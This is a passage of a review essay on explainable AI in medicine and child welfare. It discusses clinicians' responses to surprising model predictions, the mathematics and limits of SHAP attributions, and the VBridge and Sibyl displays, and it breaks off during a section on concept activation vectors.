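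The clinicians repeatedly asked which features had driven the prediction, so that they could compare them with their own judgement, as described earlier, and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They accepted a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short. But all ten said that they would tell whether a tool was working by its "alignment with expectations and clinical presentation". Checking a tool against how the patient turns out is sound, but checking it against expectations is the scoring method that makes a 95% accurate model look 77% accurate. The sample was small, and Tonekaboni and colleagues chose people who already knew about machine-learning tools.

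People outside medicine also want explanations to help resolve disagreements with AI. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 laypeople about four decisions in health, safety, finance and education, and had them choose and sort cards showing different kinds of explanation. The resulting design guide lists resolving disagreement with AI as a separate goal from calibrating trust or detecting bias. For example, an estate agent might want to know why an AI's price estimate differs from their own, while a house seller might use an explanation of the estimate to raise the property's value.

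In *Unlocking the black box*, Hassan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) conducted 28 interviews with clinicians in Norway and Egypt, along with observations, using scenarios in which the clinician's judgement differed from the AI's. The clinicians probed opaque predictions themselves, and probed more when they had an explanation. With explanations, they also expressed more trust in the AI and more readiness to learn from it, and some reconsidered their first judgement. These results are encouraging, but clinicians may act differently with a patient waiting than they say they would in a scenario, and experiments and fieldwork have produced more mixed results.

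### General practitioners and a cancer risk score

The QCancer algorithm estimates a patient's risk of having an undiagnosed cancer. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, tested it on 157 general practitioners (GPs) in England, without telling them its name. Each GP read 20 descriptions of invented patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer, estimated the risk, and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to refer the patient urgently. They then saw QCancer's estimate and could revise both answers.

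The GPs changed their answer on the referral scale in 26% of the 3,140 responses, but switched from referring to not referring, or the reverse, in only 3%. The changes raised the share of appropriate decisions slightly, from 63% to 68%, judged by a 3% risk threshold from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England.

The odds of a change were almost three times as high when the GP had underestimated the risk as when the GP had overestimated it. One GP found the algorithm helpful when it supported a decision, but often ignored a low score for a patient they would have referred. This resembles confirmation bias, but a cautious doctor would do the same, because missing a cancer is far worse than making an unnecessary referral, although the calculation above weighted all errors equally.

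Caution doesn't fully excuse the GPs, though, because the 3% threshold already allows for it. Referring at 3% makes sense if a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral (0.97 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 32). A GP who refers well below 3% "to be safe" is adding a second safety margin. However, Kostopoulou and colleagues doubted that many GPs knew of the threshold.

Half the GPs had first read a description of how well the algorithm had performed and how researchers had built it from the records of 2.5 million patients. Of these, 90% said they would definitely or probably trust it. The description made GPs' attitudes to the algorithm more positive but had no detectable effect on their decisions. A GP can't tell from an algorithm's good general reputation whether it is right about the patient in front of them.

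Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, analysed the same GPs' risk estimates and came to a more optimistic conclusion. They used a standard measure from research on advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A GP who starts with an estimate of 20%, sees an algorithm's estimate of 4% and settles on 12% has moved 8 of the 16 percentage points toward the algorithm, giving its advice a weight of 0.5. In earlier studies, mostly of students doing low-stakes tasks, people often gave advice a weight of only 0.2 to 0.3. Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, still describes this discounting as one of the most consistent findings in the field. But the GPs on average weighed the algorithm's estimates equally with their own, and its influence did not fall much when the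 two conflicted.

So a surprising estimate changed the GPs' beliefs more readily than their actions, partly because an estimate can move from 20% to 12% without crossing a GP's threshold for referral. Pálfi and colleagues also list possible causes of discounting advice in general, such as overconfidence and anchoring on one's first answer. Another possible cause is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advice, as happens when a prediction comes without an explanation.

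Clinicians do not simply dislike advice from a machine. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, 283 palliative-care professionals estimated whether patients would survive for two weeks, before and after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from another clinician. Participants gave the advice more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm, by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Algorithmic advice may still take more effort to accept. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two similar experiments with X-rays of possible fractures, in which participants took longer to respond when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

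### Cardiologists who overruled a better model

The clearest case of a wasted model concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Catheter ablation, a procedure to treat it, works less well once the rhythm has lasted more than a year, but patients often can't say when it began. *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation* (Shimoo, Senoo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built to predict whether it had lasted that long. The model was correct for 81.8% of the 44 test patients.

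Ten cardiologists judged the same 44 patients and were right 63.9% of the time. They then saw the model's prediction for each patient, with SHAP attributions, and their accuracy rose to 71.6%. Copying the model would have raised it to 81.8%, but 17.3% of their final answers differed from the model's predictions.

The first group of cardiologists may not have known that the model was better, so Shimoo and colleagues showed that group's scores to ten more cardiologists before testing them. The second group's scores rose from 59.8% to 68.2%, and 20.9% of their final answers differed from the model's, a rate not significantly different from the first group's.

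The question had only two answers, so whenever the cardiologists and the model disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The second group's final accuracy was 13.6 percentage points below the model's, and the group disagreed with the model in 20.9% of cases. The model alone was therefore right in about 17.2% of all cases and the cardiologists alone in about 3.7%, since these shares add up to 20.9% and differ by about 13.6 points. This means the second group was right less than a fifth of the time when it overruled the model. For the first group, the proportion was about a fifth, or 29% if the true disagreement rate was 24.3%, the figure in the paper's discussion.

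The explanations may even have encouraged the cardiologists to overrule the model. Eighteen of the 20 considered the size of the left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, important for the decision, but the model gave it very little weight. Shimoo and colleagues suggest that this was because doctors had tended not to select patients with particularly large atria for the procedure, so few of them were in the data. Atrial size was therefore not very informative in this group of patients. A cardiologist who saw that the model almost ignored it could reasonably have concluded that the model was bad, although ignoring it was probably correct. We can't tell whether this happened, because nobody saw the predictions without the SHAP values, but it would fit the earlier experiment with employment counsellors.

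The study is small, and its patients all came from one hospital. Even so, the cardiologists' confidence is hard to defend, because they were right about 60% of the time on the task.

### Radiologists at work

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for over 500 hours, across more than 1,000 cases. Three departments each had an AI tool, one for lung cancer, one for breast cancer and one for children's bone age. The radiologists formed their own view first and then looked at the AI's result, which came without an explanation. In all three departments, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's view in most cases.

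That is far more disagreement than the yes/no example allows, since two judges who are right about 80% and 85% of patients can disagree about at most 35% of them. But these tools were answering more detailed questions. A chest scan can contain hundreds of small white circles, and the AI could differ from the radiologist about any of them. To judge bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, the radiologists compared an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that had one picture for each year of age, while the AI gave answers like "11 years 8 months". This is a clear example of the semantic gap, because a radiologist cannot see eight months on an X-ray and could not have defended the figure.

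The lung radiologists were the only ones who regularly changed their minds. When the AI marked an area they had not, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked up earlier scans. One radiologist who found three unexpected marks rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "AI interrogation". The radiologists never learned why the AI had marked a spot, but they could examine the spot themselves.

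The breast radiologists saw more than 100 patients a day, averaging under three minutes each, and usually dismissed unexpected marks after a quick look. The bone-age radiologists compared the same X-ray with the same textbook again and rarely changed their answer. Some doubted themselves, including one who wondered whether the algorithm was off, then added, "Or maybe I was off". But with only one image of each hand, they had little new evidence to show whether the error was theirs or the algorithm's.

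Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things affect whether radiologists investigate a surprise: whether the tool reduces their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much they can do with the image. They couldn't say which department responded correctly, because they had no long-term information about the patients. The breast radiologists' habit may have been a sensible response to a tool that marked a lot of harmless tissue. In one case, though, a radiologist called a patient back about a spot the AI hadn't marked, and a colleague judged it benign a week later.

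### When the prediction agrees and is wrong

A wrong prediction that matches the clinician's own mistake causes no surprise, so nobody has a reason to look again. This happens to 3 patients in 100 in the first row of the table and to 9 in the second. In the second row, that is nearly as many as the 11 patients about whom only the clinician is wrong, but for those 11 the surprising prediction at least gives the clinician a reason to check.

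Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists move on quickly when the AI agreed with them. One said that if neither she nor the AI saw any nodules, "then okay, we're good!" This is reasonable if the radiologist and the AI make different mistakes, but much less so if both have trouble seeing the same nodule behind a rib. Users have little chance of discovering which is true. Lebovitz and colleagues note that the "ground truth" for testing such tools often consists of other experts' judgements, so an error that experts share can count as a correct answer.

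Confirmation bias therefore makes clinicians reject some correct predictions that surprise them and accept some incorrect predictions that don't. Only the rejections show up as a loss of trust, so a model that repeated its users' mistakes could even score highest in a survey of trust.

Clinicians also accept wrong advice in cases they might have judged differently on their own. The Radiological Society of North America reports an experiment in which radiologists and other physicians made diagnoses with advice from an AI. Some received local explanations, which concern the individual prediction, and others received global explanations, which describe how the model works in general. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was incorrect, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1%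 with global ones. Physicians also spent less time on the advice when they had local explanations.

These results are hard to reconcile with those for the cardiologists, who stuck to their own answers. Timing may explain the difference, because the cardiologists, the GPs and the radiologists in the field study had all chosen an answer before they saw the AI's. A clinician who is still undecided has no answer for the prediction to contradict. Kottler told Knowable Magazine in 2026 that AI can change a radiologist's level of suspicion without the radiologist realising it. The same person might therefore defer to one prediction and resist another. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar describes radiologists as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". He proposes giving doctors and AI separate tasks, such as letting AI clear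 normal scans, so that fewer cases need two opinions.

### Do explanations restore trust?

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies, selected from 778 screened articles, that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation.

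The five-to-three split is weaker evidence than it appears. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate or worse in all ten studies. The five positive studies include a survey that asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations would make them more inclined to use AI, a test with ten physicians, and a study that did not clearly report its number of participants. One of the three studies that found no effect had only two participants. Another is more informative because it had 223. In that study, marks on X-rays showing the basis of the AI's advice improved the diagnoses of emergency and internal medicine physicians but not those of radiologists, and changed neither group's confidence.

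The two mixed studies come closest to the problem of surprising predictions. In one, physicians and pharmacists making prescribing decisions sometimes skipped the explanations or consulted them only to confirm their existing views. In the other, clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them spot incorrect recommendations. This greater deference would score as a success on a trust questionnaire. None of the ten studies assessed how much trust would have been appropriate.

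The review's search ended in March 2023, and later work has not settled the matter. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up to the QCancer experiments in which GPs also saw a chart of how much each symptom and risk factor contributed to the score. The chart increased neither their trust in the algorithm nor their use of it, possibly because they found the chart hard to understand. The paper also cites an experiment with intensive-care doctors in which feature attributions had no benefit over the recommendation alone for prescribing. The clinicians Hassan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 did say they would reconsider their judgements. The positive and negative findings therefore differ partly in whether researchers recorded opinions or decisions.

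Existing evidence doesn't show that explanations reliably restore a clinician's trust after a surprising prediction. It also gives little reason to want explanations to restore trust, unless they do so more for correct predictions than for incorrect ones.

### "Why not what I expected?"

One reason explanations disappoint may be that they answer the wrong question. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham et al., 2025) argues that people who ask a system to explain itself have usually just been surprised. They ask "why?" but mean "why not what I expected?" An explanation that answers the second question is called contrastive.

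Spillner and colleagues give the example of a household robot that puts a birthday cake out on the patio. If the owner asks why, "because it has to stay cool" is true but useless, since the owner already knows that. The owner wants to know why the cake isn't in the fridge, and the answer is that it's too big. They call the facts and beliefs that the robot and the owner don't share their "uncommon ground", and argue that the reason for the surprise must lie there.

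Suppose the model predicts a 34% risk of complications for the patient with the rising heart rate, and the clinician expected about 15%. A feature attribution explains why the prediction is higher than the average patient's 10%, but the clinician wants to know why it is higher than 15%. A contrastive explanation could help with that: "If the heart rate had stayed level, the predicted risk would have been 16%." The clinician now knows that the disagreement is about the trend and can investigate why. If they had not seen the latest readings, the model had information they lacked. If they had seen the readings but dismissed them, they may have made a mistake. If they know that a nurse has just stopped a drug that was slowing the heart, and the model has no record of this, they have good reason to override the prediction.

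When there are several possible diagnoses, the system also needs information about which one the clinician expected. If a model predicts pneumonia, a doctor who suspected heart failure needs a different explanation from one who suspected a blood clot in the lung. The software could prompt the clinician for this information or try to infer it. Spillner and colleagues propose that it store its past interactions with each user and present whatever is most likely to be new to them. In several of these studies, clinicians had already reached a view before they saw the prediction, so a simpler option for hospitals is to have the software record that view, though this would require some extra typing. Some experimental displays already change when the clinician and model disagree.

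A contrastive explanation would not remove confirmation bias. It shows clinicians exactly which step they would have to reject to keep their first opinion, and some will reject it too easily. A robot's owner can generally check by looking in the fridge, but a radiologist may wait years to find out whether a nodule was cancer.

The proposal also depends on the system using explicit facts and rules that a person can recognise and dispute, such as "the cake is too big for the fridge". A neural network has no list of such facts and rules, so a contrastive explanation of its output might be "the prediction would have been pneumonia if the 412th number in the embedding had been lower", which no clinician could check against a patient. Somebody has to connect the model's features to things that clinicians can see, measure or look up before its contrastive explanations are useful to them.

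## Showing record-based predictions in clinical terms

Predictions from medical records should be easier to explain to clinicians than predictions from images, because many of the inputs, such as age and blood pressure, are ones clinicians already use. But engineers have often turned much of the record into features that no clinician uses. Displays for these predictions usually start from SHAP values, and they have to connect any such features back to the patient.

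### How SHAP divides a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction and adds the patient's features one at a time. It credits each feature with the change in the prediction when that feature is added. That change can depend on which features were added earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

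Suppose a model predicts the risk of complications after surgery from only two features, heart-rate slope and age. Its average prediction across patients is 10%. For one patient, it predicts 22% on average given only the slope and 14% on average given only the age. Given both, it predicts 34%.

| Order | Credit to slope (points) | Credit to age (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope first | 22 − 10 = 12 | 34 − 22 = 12 |
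| Age first | 34 − 14 = 20 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 16 | 8 |

The two SHAP values add up to 24 percentage points, the difference between this patient's 34% and the average of 10%. For a model with n features, the SHAP value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is a group of features that does not include i, |S| is its size, and the sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one. v(S) is the average prediction given only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in that average when feature i joins the group. The first bracket is the proportion of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. (3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.) For the slope, S is either empty or contains only age, and each case has a weight of one half.

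Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive division that meets three conditions. The shares must account for the whole prediction, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times the patient's value minus the average value. If each extra unit of slope adds 2 points and the average slope is 0.7, a slope of 6.7 contributes 12 points.

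The proof doesn't specify how to calculate v(S), and most models can't make a prediction with features missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes two common solutions. One fills in the missing features with values from patients in general, and the other uses only patients who match on the known features. The results agree only if the features are independent, which they rarely are in a medical record.

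Suppose a model uses creatinine and ignores eGFR, which laboratories calculate largely from creatinine. The average prediction is again 10% and the patient's is 34%. The first method gives all 24 percentage points to creatinine. The second gives about 12 to each, because knowing the eGFR is almost as good as knowing the creatinine. A clinician who saw 12 points beside "eGFR" would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model used it.

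### What SHAP values leave out

A SHAP value does not show how the prediction would change if the feature changed. In the two-feature example, the slope's SHAP value is 16 points, but a patient of the same age with an ordinary slope would have a prediction 20 points lower on average, 14% instead of 34%. The sign of a SHAP value also does not show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the prediction. Low and high potassium are both dangerous, so either might get a positive SHAP value, and the bar on the chart would look the same in both cases.

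Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for neural networks and other flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. They recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If a clinician wants to know what the model would predict with a normal heart rate, the software can enter a normal heart rate and run the model again.

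Even that answer describes the model, not the patient. Doctors give the strongest antibiotics to the sickest patients, so a model may learn that patients on those drugs do badly. Such a drug would then get a positive SHAP value, although stopping it could be fatal. Attributions describe causes only under certain assumptions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, researchers rarely state these assumptions, and real data satisfy them even more rarely.

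Röber, Goedhart and Birbil warn in *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) that people often take explanations to imply causes, and that researchers sometimes encourage this. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten physicians rated several kinds of explanation, including the statement that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL "would decrease risk by 15%". The model's predicted risk might fall by that much, but only evidence about treatment could show that the patient's actual risk would fall as much.

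*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to each explanation. One sample card tells a doctor that the SHAP values plotted for similar patients roughly reflect how age affects the prediction, and gives the largest and smallest changes that varying age could produce. Another warns that the plot cannot be related to the model's behaviour at all, an honest warning that gives the doctor little reason to look at the plot.

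### When a feature carries its own meaning

Suppose a display correctly reports that a heart-rate slope of 6.7 added 16 points to a patient's risk. To relate the slope to their own understanding of the patient, the clinician also needs to know whether 6.7 is high, which part of the operation it covers, and whether a loose sensor produced it.

Cinà and colleagues defended attributions for tables by arguing that most entries in a table mean something on their own. The slope fits this argument poorly. It fills one column, so the model treats it as a single low-level input, but to a clinician it is a pattern across hundreds of readings, more like a haemorrhage on a scan than a blood pressure reading.

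Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, offer a way to tell when the defence holds. They concluded from their work in five fields, including surgery and child welfare, that models are only as interpretable as their features. They also reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, of which only 30 defined the term. Seven of those 30 defined a feature as interpretable if people had chosen or designed it, or would have chosen something similar. The slope of a heart rate would easily meet that definition.

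Their taxonomy replaces the single label with several properties. A readable feature uses words the user knows, and a human-worded one uses the words the user would naturally choose. An understandable feature refers to something in the real world that the user can reason about. A feature is meaningful if the user has reason to believe it relates to the outcome, trackable if the user can trace it to the original data, and simulatable if the user could recalculate it from those data. The table applies four of these properties to features from earlier examples and to one from child welfare.

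| Feature | Readable | Understandable | Meaningful | Trackable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure of 180 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heart-rate slope of 6.7 | Yes | No | Yes | Only with a link to the readings |
| Two parents' dates of birth missing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 412th number in an embedding | No | No | No | No |

The defence therefore works for quantities that clinicians already use, in familiar units, with a plausible connection to the outcome. It fails for the slope because of the mathematics. It also fails for the missing dates of birth, even though they are described in plain English, because a child welfare screener who saw them listed as strongly lowering a child's risk could not imagine that they were protective.

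However, whether a feature seems meaningful depends on what the user already believes. The missing dates might be a real signal, for example if an agency has fuller records on families it has investigated before. Removing every feature that users find implausible would make explanations more comfortable to read but might make the predictions worse.

According to Zytek and colleagues, engineers can keep awkward features in a model if the display translates them back. The display can restore the original units, merge a dozen yes/no columns into one category, or show the raw signal beside its summary. They point out that standard software libraries have plenty of tools for preparing data for a model but few for reversing the process.

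### VBridge

VBridge (Cheng et al., 2021) is one of the most thorough attempts at this translation. It predicts complications after children's heart surgery and explains the predictions with SHAP. Cheng and colleagues designed it with two chief physicians from cardiac intensive care and four cardiology residents, who had an average of 17 years' experience. They first interviewed all six using a rough mock-up, then watched three of them use a working prototype while thinking aloud.

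They identified three problems with showing clinicians a plain list of SHAP values. Clinicians could not interpret engineered features, could not trace a feature to the records behind it, and had no evidence for judging whether a value was unusual. The database held about 1.7 million laboratory results and 750,000 readings of vital signs taken during surgery, for 1,826 operations, 25% of which led to complications.

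VBridge groups features in a hierarchy. The mean, standard deviation and slope of the pulse are grouped under "pulse", which is in turn part of "in-surgery". Because SHAP values add up, the bar for a group is the sum of the bars inside it, and a clinician can read the "pulse" bar without looking at the slope. But opposite contributions cancel. If the slope adds 15 points and the mean subtracts 14, "pulse" appears to contribute 1 point and moves down the list, although both features strongly affected the prediction.

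Each value also comes with a reference range, which helps the clinician judge whether 6.7, for example, is high. The clinician chooses a comparison group, such as infants of a similar age, and an arrow marks values above or below the range for the children in that group who had no complications. One clinician found "below the reference range" easier to accept than a contribution score alone.

But the definition of the range is questionable. Laboratories usually set a normal range so that about 95% of healthy people fall inside it. Cheng and colleagues use the 95% confidence interval of the group's mean, which measures how precisely the average is known and shrinks as the group grows. One of their case studies had a comparison group of 550 children without complications. If the children's heart rates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 beats per minute, the range would extend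 only 1.7 beats either side of the average, and the software would mark about 93% of these children as abnormal. The software may have used a wider range in practice, since several measurements in the case studies stayed within it for a whole operation.

To address the second problem, VBridge stores the path from each feature to its source. Curves on the screen connect the feature to a chart of the original readings, so clinicians don't have to search for them by hand. The software can also highlight the most influential stretches of the chart. To find them, it replaces a short run of readings with a straight line, recalculates the feature and records how much the feature changed.

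These highlights are easy to misread because they show which readings made the *feature* unusual, not which readings the model relied on. Cheng and colleagues chose this method because removing a few readings out of thousands hardly changes the prediction. But a clinician who clicked the "explain" button wanted to know whether the model had detected a sudden drop in the pulse, which the highlights could not show.

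Finally, VBridge has a what-if function, which moves one abnormal value to the edge of its reference range and runs the model again. This is the direct approach that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. One clinician used it on an infant whose operation and time on a heart-lung machine had both been exceptionally long. SHAP ranked these as the two largest contributors to the prediction, but setting either to normal did not noticeably change it, whereas changing the infant's oxygen or lactate level, which ranked lower, did. This is possibly because long operations and long times on the machine tend to occur together, so when one is reset, the other still supports the prediction. The test also creates patients who could hardly exist, such as one with a short operation and hours on the machine.

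### Working forward and backward

Cheng and colleagues noticed that clinicians used the prototype in two ways. In forward analysis, which the senior doctors preferred, clinicians read the original records and made their own prediction before looking at the model's prediction and its explanation. In backward analysis, they started with the model's prediction, picked out the features that contributed most, and traced them back to the records. Clinicians tended to work backward when they had no clear opinion.

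Forward analysis gives clinicians an opinion of their own to compare with the prediction, but they may then defend that opinion. The doctors trusted the model more when its explanation stressed the factors they had already thought risky. In backward analysis, by contrast, clinicians start from the model's answer and may look only for evidence that supports it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk of confirmation bias but did not test for it.

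They evaluated VBridge with one case study of each kind. The backward case was the infant with the long operation. The clinician, who had ten years' experience, was pleased to see the two long durations at the top of the list, which he said was "exactly what I expected". He then traced the rising lactate through the charts and rejected his first theory about its cause because the rise had begun too early. He thought the sudden drop in pulse was the likely explanation. The highlights mostly covered a different period, but he still judged the prediction trustworthy.

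The forward case shows how such a display might affect a doctor's response to a surprising prediction. A doctor with 20 years' experience reviewed an 11-month-old girl's records, found nothing seriously wrong and expected no complications. The model predicted a high risk of lung complications. Its explanation included a low level of carbon dioxide in the girl's breath, which the doctor had noticed, and two blood measurements that she had not considered. One was carboxyhaemoglobin, which she knew only as a test for carbon monoxide poisoning. The other was variation in red blood cell size, which suggested to her that the girl might be anaemic and so more prone to infection. The doctor changed her mind and decided to watch the girl more closely.

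A good explanation should work this way, but so would a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction. With hundreds of features and a strict definition of "normal", almost any child will have a few abnormal values that an experienced doctor can connect into a story. Neither case study reports what happened to the child.

Cheng and colleagues also interviewed two more clinicians, and all four praised the system. However, all four had helped to develop it, and even if only half of all clinicians liked such a display, four chosen at random would all like it one time in 16. A study of this size can show that clinicians are able to use the display, which parts they use first and where they misread it. Nobody used a plain list of SHAP values for comparison, so the study cannot show that VBridge works better than such a list or that it improves decisions.

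### Putting trends into words

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) describes a separate project in Pittsburgh that reached similar conclusions with more participants. The researchers built a model with 146 features to predict deaths in a children's intensive care unit. They showed five prototype displays of its SHAP values to 21 nurses and doctors in three focus groups.

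The participants preferred probabilities to odds, and one bar per measurement to one bar per feature. They struggled with labels such as "Cr change from min > 0.35", which means that creatinine has risen by more than 0.35 from its lowest value, and suggested "Cr has increased since minimum value". This wording omits the size of the rise, so it could describe either a small change or kidney failure. The final design therefore puts the exact values in a table below the chart, and clicking on a bar shows the original readings with the relevant points marked.

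Nurses preferred a simple, fixed display that would help them decide whether to intervene or call a doctor, while doctors wanted to explore the data. Both wanted to see the average risk, because a prediction of 40% is more alarming if the usual risk is 2%. They also wanted to know whether a patient's risk had just risen or had been high for days.

Some of their objections were about missing clinical context, which better labels would not supply. A low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, is a familiar and serious finding, and a model may rightly give it a large SHAP value. But the score means little if the patient is sedated and paralysed. The display would also need to show the treatment, which Barda and colleagues left to the surrounding electronic record.

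Clinicians were still making the same requests in 2026. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 heart specialists in Germany three explanations of one prediction that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first, although some did not understand its units until an interviewer explained them. Participants asked for normal ranges and changes over time, and one said that a predicted risk of 83% meant little unless they knew how far it had risen. An explanation can also seem too simple. One of the 11 Dutch clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed found a short list of importance scores almost "not believable" for a complex decision.

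### Sibyl and child welfare screening

The closest equivalent outside medicine is Sibyl, a display for social workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 screeners in a Colorado county, where teams spend five to ten minutes on each report. A model with 461 features scores each child from 1 to 20 on the likelihood of removal from home within two years.

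The researchers first had three teams decide past cases with the score alone. When the score conflicted with their intuition, the screeners sometimes ignored it and sometimes tried to guess the reason for it. One team looked again at a family's history because of a high score. Another team was surprised by a low score but did not reconsider, and said they did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly.

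The researchers designed Sibyl with five screens. The main one lists the SHAP value of each feature, which the screeners call a factor. A second is a what-if "sandbox", and two give general information about the model and its past predictions. The fifth showed similar past cases, but the screeners worried that it would bias their decisions, so the researchers left it out of the user studies.

Twelve data and social scientists tried the remaining screens first, followed by 13 screeners. Each participant received seven real descriptions of suspected abuse, with artificial data for the factors. The screeners found the list of SHAP values helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses, compared with 20.5% for the screen on past predictions and 16.4% for the sandbox. Nobody found the ranking of factors by general importance helpful. The scientists, who knew less about child welfare, said the model had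 influenced them "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of analyses, while the screeners said this in 15.6%.

The screeners also explained why they trusted or distrusted each prediction. Their most common reason for trust, given in 10 answers, was that the score matched their intuition. Less often, they mentioned the factors on the list or how many there were. The display also gave a few screeners relevant grounds for doubt, because they saw that the model had missed something important, such as the fact that a case was a matter for the police.

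Many of the revisions concerned wording, such as changing "Child has siblings: False" to "child does not have siblings". The model stored a child's age both as a number and as a set of yes/no columns, which could appear to contradict each other, so Sibyl merged them and added their SHAP values. The display showed ten factors by default instead of more than 400.

The researchers also avoided the word "positive" for contributions that raised the risk, because a higher risk is bad news to a screener. They used the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors". These labels are easier to read, but they can make the contributions seem causal. A negative SHAP value means only that the feature lowered the prediction, whereas a protective factor sounds like something that keeps a child safe. The label may be partly why the missing dates of birth seemed so absurd. The sandbox raised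 a similar concern. Screeners had asked what could be changed to reduce a child's risk, which the model could not be used to determine, and they worried that colleagues would take the sandbox's results as advice.

Because the data were artificial, Zytek and colleagues could not measure whether Sibyl led to better decisions.

### Effects on decisions

Many later studies of SHAP displays also collect only opinions. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average scores between 3.60 and 4.60, which the paper says should not count as evidence of clinical benefit. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) went further by having six clinicians each compare SHAP charts from two prostate cancer models for 36 patients and choose the chart that seemed to show the better prediction.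 The clinicians did not make decisions about the patients.

The earlier experiments recorded the decisions of cardiologists and general practitioners who saw charts of contributions, and the results were discouraging. But none of those charts had VBridge's reference ranges or links to the record, so the results don't rule out that a fuller display would do better.

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from a tool that gave no explanations. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county of a score like the one in Sibyl. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and teams of social workers could see the score for some families but not for others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores were available, although the teams investigated about the same proportion of families in both groups.

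The result is impressive but uncertain. The main measure, an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six components in advance, but not how to combine them.

The trial shows that people may be able to use a bare score well if they understand what went into it. The workers knew what the model predicted and which inputs it used, including that the score was based mostly on a family's history and took no account of the new allegation. They had also practised on examples in which following the score would have been wrong. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to piece together the family's past and could concentrate on what had changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases. The trial does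 not show that explanations are useless, because no team received them.

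## Finding clinical concepts inside a model

The Colorado social workers could learn what went into their score because its inputs were entries in a family's record. An image model's inputs are pixels, and the information it extracts from them is spread across the numbers of an embedding. Researchers have tried three ways of connecting those numbers to concepts, meaning properties that clinicians have a name for. They can search a finished model for a clinician's concept, build a new model around a list of concepts, or extract the patterns a model has learned and name them afterwards.

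### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is a direction in a model's embedding space that stands for a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it, along with a test called TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find the direction for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, an analyst runs photographs of retinas with and without them through the network. Each layer of the network produces its own embedding of a photograph, and the analyst records the embeddings from one layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept vector has length 1 and points at right angles to this boundary, towards the side with microaneurysms.

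The network does not need retraining, and the photographs can come from outside its training data. In one of their tests on everyday objects, Kim and colleagues collected only 30 pictures of each concept.

Finding a direction shows that the embedding contains information about the concept, but the network might not use it. TCAV therefore calculates what would happen to the network's score for a diagnosis if the embedding moved a very small distance along the arrow. This quantity is the directional derivative:

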